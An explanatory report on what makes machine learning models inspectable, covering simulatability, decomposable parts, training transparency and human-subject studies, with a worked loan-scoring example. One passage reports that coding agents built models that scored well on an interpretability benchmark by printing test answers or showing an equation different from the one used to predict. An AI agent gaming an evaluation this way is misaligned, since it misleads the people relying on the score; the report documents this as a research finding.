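# Criteria for What Makes a Machine Learning Model's Behaviour Inspectable

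## What it means to inspect a model

A machine learning model is a rule for turning data about a case into a prediction. A computer works the rule out from past examples instead of a programmer writing it. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals use them to estimate who is at risk, and the US justice system uses their scores in bail and parole decisions. People commonly call some models transparent and others opaque, or "black boxes". The distinction is much less clear than these terms suggest, because researchers have proposed several tests for it, and a model can pass one and fail another.

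All the tests are meant to make the idea of inspectability exact. A model is inspectable if someone with access to it can find out how and why it produces its outputs. This definition is imprecise because it doesn't specify who that person is, how long they have, or what would count as having found out.

### A model small enough to see whole

A model of this kind takes *input features*, such as a person's age, and produces a *prediction*. Its *parameters* are the numbers that determine how it combines the features. A *training procedure* sets the parameters, usually by adjusting them until the predictions fit a set of examples with known answers. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write the model as a fixed function f_θ that gives a prediction f_θ(x) for an input x, where θ stands for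 the parameters. They consider Newton's law of gravity a model in the same sense, only much smaller.

Take a lender that wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay. Its model has two input features, age in years and yearly income in thousands, and computes a score:

score = −3 + 0.04 × age + 0.05 × income

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. An applicant aged 30 with an income of 40 scores −3 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 0.2, which gives a probability of about 0.55. If the lender approves everyone with a probability of 0.5 or above, equivalent to a score of 0 or above, this applicant gets the loan.

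The model has only three parameters: −3, 0.04 and 0.05. These values are invented. A real lender would collect records of old loans, each with the borrower's age, income and whether they repaid, and run a procedure that adjusts the three numbers until the probabilities fit the outcomes as well as they can. Statisticians call this logistic regression. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models this way and gives interpretability as a reason.

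A person who can see every parameter of this model can still misread it, because the weights do not affect the probability linearly. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, makes this point before it interprets anything. Raising income by 10 adds 0.5 to any applicant's score. For the applicant above, that raises the probability of repayment from 0.55 to 0.67. For a 50-year-old with an income of 80, whose score is already 3, the same increase raises it only from 0.95 to 0.97. It is therefore a mistake to read the income weight of 0.05 as "the effect of income on the chance of repayment".

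### Four things people call transparent

Suppose the lender says its model is transparent. It might mean that it has given the public access to the model by publishing the code and weights, so that anyone can run it.

Inspecting a model might mean reading public documentation of what the model is for, which data went into it, how it did in tests and where it is known to fail. A common format is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. arc42, a project that publishes guidance on documenting software, defines model transparency as this kind of documentation and distinguishes it from explainability. Mittelstadt goes further in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* and uses "transparency" only for questions about how people designed, tested and govern a system, not for questions about how the system works.

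Lipton uses the word to mean some understanding of the model's mechanism, which Mittelstadt leaves out. A lender's customers may have a fourth meaning in mind, an explanation of the one decision made about them.

Even with a three-parameter model, a lender can provide access, documentation or an explanation without the others. Suppose the lender publishes the formula but doesn't say that income is in thousands. A reader who enters 40,000 gets a score of nearly 2,000, which implies that the borrower is certain to repay, so access to the formula is worthless without that line of documentation. Or suppose the lender publishes ten careful pages on its data and tests and names both features, but withholds the weights. Or it publishes nothing, and writes to a refused applicant, aged 20 with an income of 40 (score −0.2, probability 0.45), that an income of 44 would have been enough. The letter is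 correct and useful, but it doesn't tell the applicant that age also affected the score.

Gambhir and colleagues treat access, openness, documentation and the ability to retrain a model as separate from mechanistic understanding, but insist that full understanding depends on them too. That seems right, since nobody can study a mechanism they cannot access, though gaining access may be easier than understanding the mechanism.

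### Why publishing a model may not make it understandable

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, has become the standard account of opacity in machine learning, which it traces to three sources. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides a model's workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people affected by a model cannot read code. The third is the scale and character of machine learning itself. Training optimises over many dimensions at once, without regard for how people reason, so even an expert with full access to the model may not understand it.

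Each source of opacity has its own remedy. Publication addresses secrecy. Teaching helps with lack of skill, as does an auditor who can read the code for others, but none of these does much about scale.

The owner of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, keeps its formula secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that COMPAS needs more than 130 factors but does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If so, one sentence of documentation would fix that problem, even if the formula stayed secret.

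A deep neural network whose owner has released everything is the reverse case. Such a network may have millions or billions of parameters. It passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, which produce a large number of *internal variables*, quantities that no person chose or named. Gambhir and colleagues observe that these networks are typically deterministic code that can be inspected in full, yet interpreting them is close to impossible in practice. They compare it to predicting the output of a pseudo-random number generator, where someone can read the entire program and still not know what number comes next.

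Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either "too complicated for any human to comprehend" or proprietary. The two may well feel the same to a defendant, but a court order could open a proprietary model like COMPAS to inspection, whereas it could not make a billion parameters readable.

That definition leaves out lack of skill, which is an awkward source of opacity because it depends on the reader. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which Nicholas Berente and colleagues accept that an algorithm can be adequately interpretable for one person but not for another. The loan model is a mild example, since most adults could work out the score by hand, but many of them would not know what to do with the constant e.

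### Words without fixed meanings

Much of the writing on this subject uses "interpretable" and "explainable" instead of "transparent", and the definitions of these words are even less consistent. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as what the output means, given the system's purpose. The physicists Gambhir and colleagues nearly reverse these definitions. They use interpretability for "the inner workings of a model and how it reaches its output", and explainability for the further step of connecting those workings to what scientists already know about the subject. Someone who finds out that the loan model multiplies income by 0.05 has learned about its explainability by NIST's definition, but about its interpretability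 by the physicists' definition.

Rudin distinguishes interpretability from explanation in another way. An interpretable model is usually one "constrained in model form", for instance by using few features, and an explanation is a second model that imitates a black box. By these definitions, the loan model is interpretable but has no explanation, because nobody has built a second model. Tim Miller, who brought social science research on explanation into the field, made no distinction: "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'." Both Rudin's definitions and Miller's sentence appear in the table that Zschech and colleagues compiled from thirteen works.

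Practitioners disagree nearly as much about the words "interpretability" and "explainability". Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software, ten from industry and five from universities. Seven thought the two words interchangeable. Ten connected interpretability with a model's inner workings, and ten connected explainability with accounting for its output. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how a whole profession uses the words, but if there is a loose convention, it is this distinction, and NIST's definitions conflict with it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still found three rival positions in the literature as late as October 2026: that interpretable models are explainable by default, that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse, and that the words mean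 the same.

Because there is no agreed usage, this report defines its own terms and keeps to them. A model has *transparency* if a person can understand its own workings without a separate explanation. An *opaque model*, or black box, is one whose workings people cannot understand by looking at them. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's predictions that a separate method produces after training. "Interpretable" and "explainable" appear only in discussions of sources that use them, and carry the meaning given there.

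*Inspectable* remains the general word, and its definition applies to someone *with access*. The loan model locked in a safe is therefore still inspectable, although no outsider can inspect it. This result is slightly odd but worth accepting, because secrecy depends on the owner, who can quickly end it. Whether someone with access could make sense of the model depends on both the model and the person, and is harder to define.

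### What accuracy leaves out

Papers repeatedly claimed that their models were interpretable without saying what that meant. After reading the literature, Lipton concluded that the field had no agreed definition, not even an unwritten one, and attributed the confusion to this rather than to careless writing. In Lipton's view, "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas, and people have wanted it for reasons that are not always compatible.

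Lipton traces the various reasons for wanting an interpretation to a mismatch between what training and testing measure and what matters once the model is in use. The usual measures require only the model's predictions and the correct answers. Test accuracy, for example, is the share of correct predictions on examples held back from training. Any predictive model can be evaluated this way, however opaque, so a person who has the results and still asks for an interpretation must want something these measures don't capture.

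In the best-known example, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, because asthmatics had received more aggressive treatment. The model would therefore pass a test on held-back records from the same source, which would contain the same pattern. But if hospitals used it to decide who needs care, asthmatics would get low priority and lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

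Other cases involve goals that nobody can write as a formula. A hiring model should respect the law and ordinary ethics, but training procedures don't measure either. In others, people change their behaviour in response to the model that scores them. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without spending more, which doesn't necessarily make them more likely to repay. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds a simpler case, an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange things are basketballs. It may learn to call every orange thing a basketball and still do very well on held-out pictures of the same sort.

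The loan model gives a 50-year-old 0.8 more points than a 30-year-old with the same income. A reader can see this from the weight of 0.04 per year of age, but not from the model's accuracy on held-back loans. Whether a lender may treat people that way is a question of law and fairness, which higher accuracy would not settle.

Lipton concedes that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretation serves no purpose. Mittelstadt also thinks that how a model works may be irrelevant where errors do little harm. Even when people want something that accuracy doesn't provide, looking inside the model may not provide it either, depending on what they want and how they look.

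Lipton distinguishes transparency, which addresses the question "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which addresses "what else can the model tell me?" The refused applicant who plans to apply again can use the letter about an income of 44 and may not care about the rest. An auditor who suspects that age affects the decision needs the weights, or something equally informative. People give reasons for their decisions, but no one can follow the workings of the brain that made them. Anyone who calls human decision-makers interpretable because they give reasons has therefore dropped the demand for transparency. Lipton adds that the division is not absolute, since some methods applied after training try to recover what a model's parameters are doing.

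Transparency involves several separate questions, which are hard to tell apart in the loan model because they are all so easy to answer there. Can a person carry out the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability)? Can someone state what every input, parameter and step means (decomposability), and does anyone understand the procedure that set the parameters (algorithmic transparency)? Does the model receive the age and income as the applicant wrote them, or has another program rescaled, grouped or compressed them first? Can someone trace the 0.55 back to the records and calculations that caused it, and could they still do so in a neural network? How much computing does it take to answer a precise question, such as what is the smallest change that would turn this approval into a refusal? Would a statistician, a loan officer and the applicant all get the same answers?

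## Whether a person can work through the model

Anyone who can multiply and add can work out the loan model's decision by hand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton calls this *simulatability*, the strictest kind of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in "reasonable time", step through every calculation that produces the prediction. Lipton also describes simulatability as being able to contemplate the entire model at once. This is a slightly different requirement, because some models use all their parameters for every prediction, while others use only a few.

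### Total size and the length of one calculation

Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability has two forms, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on how much computation a single prediction takes. The two coincide in the loan model because it has only three parameters and each decision uses all of them, in two multiplications, two additions and a comparison with 0.

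A person can follow a single prediction from a large decision tree without being able to grasp the whole tree. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is income above 35?", in which each answer leads to another test until the path ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, far too many for anyone to keep in mind, but each applicant passes through only 10 of the tests. A refused applicant could check the result in a minute or two, but an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats applicants in general would have to read the other 1,013 tests as well.

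A linear model with 10,000 features is usually too large for a person to take in and too slow to work through by hand, since it has 10,001 parameters and needs about 20,000 operations for each prediction. A prediction takes far fewer operations when most of the features are zero. A spam filter might have one weight for each of 10,000 words, but a message of 30 words involves at most 30 of the weights.

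Now suppose the lender replaces its formula with a very small neural network. The network computes three internal variables, each a weighted sum of age and income, set to 0 if negative. The score is a weighted sum of these three variables.

| Model | Size of the whole model | Steps for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 3 parameters | 5 |
| Balanced tree of depth 10 | 1,023 tests, 1,024 leaves | 10 |
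| Linear model, 10,000 features | 10,001 parameters | about 20,000 |
| Network with three internal variables | 13 parameters | 22 |

By either count, the network is much easier to work through than the large linear model. That is a problem for classifying all linear models and trees as transparent and all neural networks as opaque. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact network. That seems right for simulatability. But the network may not be more transparent in every sense, since nobody may be able to say what its three internal variables mean.

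In practice, decision trees do grow too large for a person to work through. Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) adopt Lipton's definition in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, with a biologist as the person who must carry out the computations. A standard tree can test only one position in a DNA sequence at a time. When they trained one to detect whether the letters TATA occur in a sequence, it had to grow deep even to fit its training examples, and it still did poorly on new ones. They therefore use a language model to propose richer tests, such as how many of the letters from position 20 to 49 are G. These tests make the tree shallower, but a biologist who starts from the raw sequence has to do the counting.

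### How long is reasonable, and for whom

Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but argues that human abilities are so limited that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) simulates how people reason and assumes that one mental calculation takes about 2 seconds. At that pace, the loan decision would take roughly 10 seconds, the small network under a minute and the 10,000-feature linear model about 11 hours. A network that multiplies by each of a billion parameters once would take more than 60 years.

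Sixty years is clearly not a reasonable time, but 11 hours is debatable. A loan officer with a queue of applicants wouldn't spend that long, but a court might pay an expert for two days to check a score that kept someone in prison. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a case like this, in which a defence attorney wants to verify a client's risk score and argue about how much small changes in the client's details would alter it.

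The person's skills and tools matter as much as their time. Slack and colleagues define simulation as running a model "independently of a computer", yet their instructions suggest typing the logistic function into Google's search bar. This is sensible, since few people can evaluate an exponential by hand, but people can simulate far more models with a calculator, and can run any model with a programming language. The criterion therefore means little unless it specifies the person's skills, tools and time. A formal version of it, called inference equivariance, includes the person in the definition.

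### What happened when people tried

Slack and colleagues tested the strict definition. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network on invented data with two to five input features. For the regression and the network, a worksheet laid out every multiplication and addition, with blanks for the results. Half the correct answers were yes and half were no, so guessing would have scored 50%.

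With the tree, 717 people (77%) got the right output, compared with 592 (64%) for the logistic regression and 556 (60%) for the network. The participants then had to say what the model would output for a slightly different input. They could see their earlier work but had no blanks for redoing it. They were right 77% of the time for the tree, 62% for the regression and 54% for the network. Slack and colleagues could not distinguish the network result from guessing.

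These are low scores for models that people routinely call interpretable. If everyone who failed to work through the logistic regression guessed, a score of 64% means only about 27% succeeded. On the first task, the study found no evidence that logistic regression was easier to simulate than the network, which gives Lipton's hard case some support.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations in each calculation. They counted 32 for a path of depth 10 through a tree, because each test includes looking up a value and checking whether the path has ended. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent over 30 minutes on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which may point to a limit of around 100 operations. But the study included no tree or regression of that size, so participants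 may have failed because the models were networks, not because the calculations were long.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier series of experiments in which people made estimates instead of giving exact answers. The 1,250 participants priced apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. Some got a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. On ordinary apartments, all the versions gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed.

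After ten practice apartments, the participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. As the researchers had expected, those who saw the two coefficients guessed best, while those who saw all eight did worse than even the people who saw none. The researchers had not planned to compare eight coefficients with none, but they found the same result in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. Eight features require only about 16 operations, well within Slack and colleagues' limit, but people who estimate by eye seem to have a much lower limit.

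### Predicting a model without running it

The participants in the apartment study didn't have to carry out every calculation, and many researchers now use "simulatability" for this weaker ability to predict a model's outputs, often with the help of an explanation. A person may be able to do this even for a model far too large to work through. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used over 2,100 human responses to test whether explanations help people make such predictions. It found that LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, improved predictions on data in tables.

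Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a large recent experiment of this type, with 340 people and 27,600 trials. Participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some saw a decision tree of depth 2 or 3 that imitated the network, some saw linear weights for three or six attributes, and some saw a mixture. When they could see the tree, participants predicted the network's answer correctly for 79% of the mushrooms and 75% of the wines. When they had to remember it, they scored 64% on both. The imitations matched the network in 90% of cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored about 90%. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, which suggests that the general public would do worse.

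Working backwards was much harder. When asked to change one attribute of a wine so that the network reversed its classification, people succeeded 44% of the time with the weights and 27% with the tree. The loan model shows why. To predict that the 20-year-old with an income of 40 will be refused, a person only has to calculate the score, −0.2. To find the income of 44 given in the lender's letter, the person must also divide 0.2 by the income weight, 0.05, and add the result to 40.

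Before the main experiment, the same researchers asked 24 students to think aloud. Many avoided exact calculation by ignoring attributes with small effects, rounding heavily, or judging by the length of the bars on the screen. One said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" and had trouble when the total was close to 0. Rough arithmetic is good enough for most loan applicants, but not for the 30-year-old with an income of 40. Rounding that applicant's 1.2 points for age down to 1 lowers the score from 0.2 to 0, which is exactly on the borderline.

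People do far better on easier questions. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read short rules for loans and fraud and said how a condition affected the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of responses were correct in all four rule formats. Finance and risk staff most often preferred rules that gave the direction of effects, while AI researchers preferred rules that assign points, so the best presentation depends on the reader even for short rules.

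### Language models in place of people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as the readers instead. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the printed description of a trained model and asked it questions about that model, using 200 tests in all. The language model passed 69% of the held-out tests when the trained model was an ordinary linear regression, and 17% when it was TabPFN, a large neural network for data in tables. Averaged over hundreds of trained models, the pass rate was 98% for ranking the most important features and 90% for simple predictions, but only 27% when five features with mixed signs all contributed.

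A high score on these tests doesn't guarantee that the reader has seen the real model. Singh and colleagues let coding agents invent models that would score well, and some of these models printed answers to the test questions in their descriptions. A less blatant one, HingeEBM, prints a simplified linear equation but makes its predictions with a more precise model that it doesn't print. It scored 71%, slightly above linear regression, although nobody could work through its actual calculations from the printed equation. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures what humans can interpret.

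The reader may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time, and a reader who always gave the true answer would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the names of the classes, which required anticipating at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only a little, most likely because the language models did the task themselves and tended to get the same difficult cases wrong.

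This makes it hard to interpret studies where explanations do help. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict how a chatbot would answer a changed version of a question. Both predicted better when they saw the chatbot's explanation of its original answer. The average gain in accuracy was about 0.30 for the weaker of two language-model judges and 0.15 for the stronger, which already predicted fairly well without help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak readers but hurt strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

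### Why good predictors can miss errors

A person who predicts a model's output only needs to know what the model does. To notice an error, they must also compare that output with the world, which takes attention to the case and knowledge that the model may lack.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the lack of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction. The result held in the second experiment but not in a third, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

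The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout. In a fourth experiment with 800 people, they showed some participants a message that the combination of rooms was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but among participants shown the message the difference was not significant. Information overload explains this pattern well. However, all four experiments tested members of the public on linear models of apartment prices, and professionals may behave differently.

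*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found that the two abilities do not always go together. The number of features had no detectable effect on whether people could tell which of two models was more accurate, although people had found Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' model easier to predict when it used fewer features.

The coefficients can still help people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at their own model's coefficients and asking where it would go wrong. The loan model has a similar flaw. An 80-year-old with no income scores −3 + 3.2 + 0 = 0.2, the same as the 30-year-old who earns 40, and gets the loan. A clerk and an auditor can simulate the model equally well, but the clerk who works through that application correctly will approve it and may not notice a problem.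 An auditor who reads the weights and looks for absurd cases will soon see that everyone aged 75 or over qualifies without any income.

### Following the steps without knowing the reasons

Even the auditor may not know why the model gives 0.04 points for each year of age. Older borrowers might have more savings, or the lender might once have accepted older applicants only after a strict check, making those in its records unusually reliable. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but in the second, the model would overrate older applicants once the lender dropped the check.

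The eight-feature apartment model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to offset its overlap with the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms. A participant could multiply by this weight correctly without knowing why an extra room should lower the predicted price, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think some participants may have taken it for a mistake.

To keep prior knowledge from affecting their results, Slack and colleagues generated artificial data and labelled the inputs with letters from a to e. The inputs had no real-world meaning, so the 717 people who ran the decision tree correctly had nothing to understand beyond its steps.

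## Whether the parts and the training procedure can be understood

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* has a separate criterion, *decomposability*, which a model meets if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. In a decision tree, one of these parts might be a test that picks out "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a linear model, it might be a coefficient that gives the strength of the association between one feature and the outcome. In the loan model, the coefficient 0.05 means that an applicant gains 0.05 points for each extra thousand of income. A model with anonymous features fails however simple it is, because its inputs have no intuitive explanation.

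Huynh and colleagues also require that a person be able to inspect each part's contribution to the prediction in isolation. This requirement is much harder to satisfy.

### One curve per feature

Generalized additive models, or GAMs, seem to satisfy both versions. A GAM replaces each straight-line term of a linear model with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that depends on a single feature. The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the terms add up. For the loan model, g converts the probability of repayment back into the score. The loan model is therefore a GAM in which both curves are straight lines. A lender that thinks repayment improves until age 55 and then worsens could replace 0.04 × age with a curve that rises and falls.

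A person can read the curves in a generalized additive model (GAM) without a formula. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains that software usually divides each feature into bins and gives each bin a constant, so each curve is a step function that anyone can plot. To get a prediction, a person reads one value off each graph and adds them up. Some GAMs also have terms for pairs of features, which a heat map can show.

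### The pneumonia models

The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatics shows why readable parts are useful. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients needed hospital care and which could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

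Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, which arose because asthmatics received more aggressive care.

The project decided not to use the networks on patients because they might have learned other patterns like the asthma one that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The asthma problem itself could be fixed, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, lists several ways to do it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining. The project chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that a person could change by hand.

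Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pair terms on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. The model has 46 features and 56 terms. One of its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and an expert could delete that graph or redraw it. Two others showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, patterns the original project had missed. The graph for heart rate had such an odd shape that the researchers checked the data and found no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had recorded every normal heart rate as 0.

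This is good evidence that readable parts help experts find problems, but the experts need to know already what the graph should look like. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an artefact of the model. The graph is readable but doesn't show which explanation is right. *BAM* (2026) objects that free-form curves like these can be hard to interpret on their own, and restricts each curve to a compact formula.

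### When a weight changes sign

A part can also mislead when its meaning seems obvious. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Suppose a clinic has these records (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu among them | Unvaccinated | Flu among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
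| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

In both age groups, vaccinated people catch flu half as often as unvaccinated people. In the clinic as a whole they catch it more often, because most of them are old and old people catch more flu. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +0.41. Adding age group as a second feature changes that weight to about −0.80.

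Both weights are correct. The positive one is right for predicting flu from vaccination status alone. The negative one compares people in the same age group, which is closer to what a patient deciding about the vaccine wants to know. But someone who sees only "vaccination: +0.41" will probably conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

A part can therefore be readable while its meaning depends on the other parts. A weight gives the difference its feature makes between cases that are alike in every other feature of the model, so nobody can interpret it without the list of those features. Even with that list, the weight may not be a causal effect, since the clinic may have left out something else that matters. Curves have the same limitation. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of the remaining graphs would change if they added or removed features and trained the model again.

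This also limits the usefulness of Huynh and colleagues' condition. Anyone can isolate the number of points that vaccination adds to a score, but doing so does not explain what those points mean.

### The same predictions from different parts

The two models in the flu example make different predictions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that once models have terms for pairs of features, two models can make identical predictions even though their parts seem to contradict each other.

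Suppose the lender wants to give one extra point to applicants who have both their own home and a permanent job. It could give 0 points for the home, 0 for the job and 1 for having both. Or it could give 1 point for the home, 1 for the job and −1 for having at least one of them. Either way, applicants with both get 1 point and everyone else gets 0, so no test of the model's outputs could tell the two versions apart. Yet a home seems to be worth nothing by itself in the first version and a full point in the second.

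Lengerich and colleagues allow a pair term to contain only what the single-feature terms cannot account for. Their algorithm repeatedly moves the average of each row and column of the pair's table into the single-feature terms, until every average is zero. The predictions stay the same, and only one set of parts satisfies the rule. When they applied the algorithm to models of real data, some of the apparent effects reversed.

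But an average depends on who is in the data. If half the applicants own homes, independently of their jobs, a permanent job adds 0.5 points on average. If 90% own homes, it adds 0.9 points, although every applicant's score is the same as before. So the reader of such a model needs to know the population as well as the other features.

The choice of training procedure can matter as much. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares GAMs trained with different algorithms on records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. Three of the models had similar accuracy but very different curves. One showed almost no effect of race, while the other two showed a clear effect. A defendant's length of stay had no effect in one model and a strong effect in another.

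Part of the reason is that related features can stand in for each other. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) describes the terms of such a model as competing to explain the same variation. An algorithm that always improves the curve for the most useful feature first tends to leave the other curves flat. A flat curve for race may then mean only that another feature, such as postcode, carries the same information. An auditor looking for discrimination would be reassured by the flat curve, even though the model could still discriminate through postcode.

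Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based algorithms that spread the effect over more features. Tree-based models can also show sudden jumps. In intensive-care data, the risk of death fell sharply where a measure of blood oxygen was exactly 332. That was the average value, filled in for patients without a measurement, most of whom were healthier. A generalized additive model (GAM) built from smooth curves couldn't represent the drop.

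### Knowing what training will do

A reader needs to know something about the training procedure to interpret the curves it produced. Lipton's third criterion, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns this procedure rather than the finished model. The standard example is a proof that training reaches a unique solution.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible. In the loan model, each past borrower adds −ln(p) to the loss if they repaid and −ln(1 − p) if they didn't, where p is the model's predicted probability that they would repay. Every choice of the three parameters has a total loss, and these totals form a surface over the possible choices. For logistic regression the surface is *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. So if no small change to the parameters reduces the loss, no large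 change does either.

A convex loss doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Suppose the lender records monthly income as well as yearly income. The model could put a weight of 0.05 on yearly income and 0 on monthly income, or −0.05 on yearly and 1.2 on monthly, and every score would be the same. In the second version, earning more would seem to lower a person's score. There may also be no solution. If some score separates everyone who repaid from everyone who didn't, larger weights always fit better and training never finishes. The usual remedy for both problems is to add a small penalty on the squares of the weights, which gives the loss exactly one lowest point.

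The loss of a neural network is not convex, as the small network with three internal variables shows. Swapping two of its internal variables, along with their weights, changes no prediction. The best setting of the parameters therefore has up to six equally good copies. If the loss were convex, the average of these copies would be just as good. But in the average all three internal variables are identical, so the network is equivalent to one with a single internal variable and will usually fit worse.

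Training starts a network from random parameters and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce its error, so two runs can end with different parameters. Lipton wrote in 2016 that these methods were clearly powerful, but that nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. This matters most to someone who retrains a model automatically. A lender that refits its logistic regression every month knows that it will get the best fit to the new records, but if it used a network, it would have to check.

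Even if a training procedure is guaranteed to find the best fit to the data, the resulting model can be misleading because the data are. The pneumonia project's logistic regression had a well-understood training procedure, but it wrongly learned that asthma protects people with pneumonia.

Simple models do not always come from simple training. A lender that wants the best formula using only 5 of 50 possible features has about 2.1 million combinations to consider. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that such limits make training non-convex and NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Slow training can still be well understood. Ordinary tree-building software picks the best next test at each step and may miss the best tree. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) also tested GOSDT, which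 searches for a provably optimal tree. It produced smaller trees but took up to a hundred times as long. "Understanding the training procedure" could mean being able to describe its steps, which is easy for the ordinary method, or having a proof about its result, which only GOSDT provides.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Lipton's criteria treat a model as a mathematical object. But a computer program makes the actual loan decision, and it may not implement the mathematics correctly. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency that take this into account.

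*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. In machine learning, this includes knowledge of the training procedure, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, and of the rule that training produces. People may know the steps used to train a deep network but understand little of the rule it learned.

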